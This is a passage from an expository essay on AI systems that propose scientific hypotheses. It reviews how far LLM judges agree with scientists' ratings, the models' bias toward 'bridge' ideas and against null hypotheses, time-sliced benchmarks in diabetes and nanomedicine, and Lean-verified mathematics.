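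*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes two systems that do more than write a sentence. In Co-Scientist, several AI agents propose, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. Robin also proposes experiments and revises its hypotheses after analysing the results. Laboratory work has supported some of Co-Scientist's hypotheses. People still choose the objectives, and King finds that no system yet has the breadth and independence of a first-rate scientist. But these systems can handle much of the context that LBD left out, though choosing which of their ideas to believe is harder.

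### Who marks the answers?

A written idea is harder to check than a pair of concepts because it has no single later paper to match, and two people can describe the same idea in different words. When Wang and colleagues scored ideas automatically by their similarity to the text of the real paper, small models trained for the task beat the GPT models, although the human raters had clearly preferred GPT-4. GPT-4's longer answers probably lowered its automatic scores and may also have helped it with the raters, so neither result reflects only the quality of the ideas.

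Developers relied on judges instead, and increasingly used other language models as judges because experts are slow and expensive. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the assessment of ideas is vague and subjective because there are no standard measures.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of model judges, reported in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They took the central puzzle from each of 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses. They then asked the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate hypotheses about their own puzzles for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say whether they would pursue them. After removing careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

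The model judges' scores correlated only weakly with these scientists' ratings. No correlation was above 0.35, so a judge's scores accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the experts' ratings. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, while the judges scored nearly everything a little above the middle of the scale. The judges also gave higher scores to ideas written by language models. One judge gave these ideas an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty, compared with 4.36 for the authors' own hypotheses. A system that uses such a judge to choose its best ideas may well select for the style of a language model.

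Expert opinion is a noisy standard too. Bao and colleagues found that when two conference reviewers compared the same two papers, they agreed on the better one only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model that the team trained on the scientists' ratings did somewhat better, correctly predicting 69% of the time which of two biology hypotheses an author would find more novel. The tasks differ, but the results suggest that much of the problem with model judges can be fixed. The trained model would still only predict what scientists like, and they mostly liked safe ideas. When they decided whether they wanted to pursue a hypothesis, its probability of being true had more than twice as much influence as its novelty. Scientists apparently rank surprising ideas too low, as Smalheiser had complained that LBD programs did.

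Many developers don't report checking novelty. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of research, most of them in computing. The developers of 83% had released their code, but only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new. A second reader often disagreed about how to classify the novelty checks, so the 38% is approximate.

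Some benchmarks hide a real paper and test whether a system can rediscover its findings, which avoids the need to judge novelty. Ding and colleagues report that the best agents passed one such benchmark only about 20% of the time. Rediscovery is a stricter test than predicting that two terms will appear together, but like time-slicing, it gives no credit for an excellent idea that nobody has published.

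### Few refusals, many bridges

Bao and colleagues also looked for null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. One might be that magnesium does nothing for migraine patients who already get enough of it. Authors proposed a null hypothesis in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the papers where authors had proposed one, no model did.

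The comparison is a little unfair, because the authors may already have seen preliminary results that pointed to a null. Still, the models tended not to predict null results because journals publish fewer negative findings, which left the models fewer to learn from. LBD programs were no better, since every pair they predicted was a link that might exist.

Chen and colleagues compared the kinds of idea that language models propose with those in 11,683 published papers. For each paper, they gave nine models the titles and abstracts of four to eight closely related earlier papers and asked for a new idea. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas were "bridges", which start from the complaint that some literatures, methods or bodies of evidence are disconnected. Only 12% of the human ideas were bridges. People more often replaced a faulty part, separated two things that others had confused,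 or worked out the theory behind a known effect than the models did.

Fish oil for Raynaud's disease was a bridge in this sense, so language models are strongly biased toward the type of idea that Swanson made famous. An ABC program would score 100%, because it can only propose bridges. Models are much narrower than human researchers on this measure, but broader than the programs they replaced.

The task itself probably encouraged bridges, since someone who gets six abstracts and a request for a new idea will naturally try to combine them. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts. Giving two models summaries of the full papers didn't reduce it, and neither did letting them reason for longer. In one small model, longer reasoning raised the share of bridges from 50% to 71%.

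Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from reasoning models were as diverse as those from human authors, while those from other models clustered together. This finding seems to conflict with the one above because the two teams measured different things. Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the hypotheses were in an embedding, and that distance depends heavily on subject matter. If a model proposed one bridge between immunology and sleep and another between two kinds of battery research, the two would count as diverse even if the reasoning was the same.

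### Keeping the cut-off dates and the sources

Some developers combined language models with older LBD methods. In BioVerge, the diabetes benchmark from 2025, Yang and colleagues gave an AI agent access to about 10.6 million extracted relations and 8.9 million papers, all from before 1 January 2024. The agent could look up the shortest path between two concepts, read abstracts, propose a relation with an explanation, and then evaluate and revise its proposal. Yang and colleagues ran all the tests with GPT-4o mini, a small model they chose partly to reduce the risk that the answers were in its training data.

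| Method | Relation matched the 2024 finding | Relation absent from the older data |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, reasoning step by step | 36.7% | 94.4% |
| Model given relevant articles | 43.4% | 93.2% |
| Best agent | 38.4% | 100% |
| Best agent without self-evaluation | 33.9% | 100% |
| Best agent with only the network of relations | 28.8% | 98.9% |

The agent did slightly worse than a model that was given relevant articles, although the gap is only nine of the 177 cases and could be due to chance. The agent's perfect novelty score means little, because a wrong relation is usually absent from the older data too. Self-evaluation improved the result by about eight cases, but it can also make results worse. When Yang and colleagues used separate agents to write and evaluate, and raised the score needed for acceptance from 30 to 90, the share of matches fell from 26% to 17.5%.

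One of their examples shows why traceable sources are still useful. The agent proposed that heavy metals cause diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, through oxidative stress. This is an ordinary A–B–C chain written as a sentence. The agent then retrieved five papers on heavy metals and oxidative stress, whose subjects included cancer, kidney damage, a worm and an alga. None was about the retina, yet the agent gave its hypothesis 75 out of 100. Anyone who read the five titles would see how little support there was, but the score alone might impress a user.

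*Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (Viviers, de Bruin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious hybrid system for nanomedicine, which uses tiny particles to deliver drugs or detect disease. The system mapped papers by similarity and looked for sparse regions between clusters. For each region, it assembled a set of papers, and a language model wrote hypotheses from them. The model had to cite each paper by its identifier and label anything unsupported as an assumption.

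One hypothesis was that an injectable gel holding mRNA vaccine particles and an immune stimulant would make protection last longer than an ordinary injection. It includes a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, which a pair of concepts can't do, and a reader can still look up the five papers behind it. Those papers were about gels and scaffolds for uses such as treating tumours and repairing bone, and the system's own audit marked the idea as under-supported. Human reviewers gave it 3.75 out of 5.

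To test the system, Viviers and colleagues restricted it to papers from before 2020 and compared its hypotheses with papers from 2020 to 2025. Of 195 hypotheses:

- 10.8% recovered the specific later paper the test was looking for.
- 61.0% missed that paper but resembled some other later paper.
- 27.7% closely matched work already published by the end of 2019.
- 0.5%, a single hypothesis, matched nothing.

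The 10.8% is a best case, because for each task the researchers kept the hypothesis that came closest to the later paper. Among the hypotheses they set aside, the figure was 3.6%. The 61.0% is weaker evidence, because a match in general background was enough to count. Without results from a simpler method for comparison, it is unclear how often any sensible sentence about nanoparticles would also count as a match.

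The cut-off also applied only to the papers that the model could cite. The model's training data almost certainly included text written after 2019, so some of its apparent predictions may have come from that text. Older LBD programs didn't have this problem, because they used only what was in the database.

The system's success at recovering later papers was also a poor guide to the value of its ideas. It did best on biosensors, recovering the specific later paper 27.1% of the time, but reviewers gave the biosensor ideas the lowest average score for importance of the four subjects, 1.93 out of 5. The reviewers were judging in hindsight, and an idea from 2019 may look ordinary once others have carried it out.

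### Where a computer can check the answer

In mathematics, AI models can already try any argument and have a computer reject the ones that don't work. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents this as the reason researchers can trust mathematics generated by AI. In January 2026, according to a timeline by Lean FRO, the organisation that develops the language, people and AI systems together produced Lean proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

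Lean FRO also lists two competition results. Google DeepMind's AI reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a program called AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition, a hard exam for undergraduates.

The Lean proofs are strong evidence that a system's output can be checkable without being narrow. Lean requires statements to be precise, but they can express far more than a link between two concepts. This precision usually makes formal proofs longer than ordinary ones. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), they are probably many times longer in that field, which would explain why people had formalised few of its theorems.

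The checker also doesn't show which statements are worth proving. People had already chosen Erdős's problems and the competition questions, and Ding and colleagues report that machines and people differ in which new conjectures they rate as interesting. So Smalheiser's problem of ranking ideas by importance remains even in mathematics.

Biomedicine has no equivalent of Lean, because no computer can work out from the literature whether magnesium prevents migraine. Suppose a model writes 1,000 ideas and ten are right. If the ideas are proofs, Lean can find all ten. If they are treatments and there is money for five trials, five chosen at random would include 0.05 correct ideas on average. For an even chance of including at least one, a judge would need to choose ideas with about a 13% chance of being right, instead of 1%. The model judges tested so far agree too weakly with experts to give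 much confidence that they could do this.

Faster experiments would help, and a few fields already have them. King describes Adam, a robot he helped to build, which generated competing hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised them based on the results. Yeast can grow overnight, whereas a trial of magnesium for migraine takes months.
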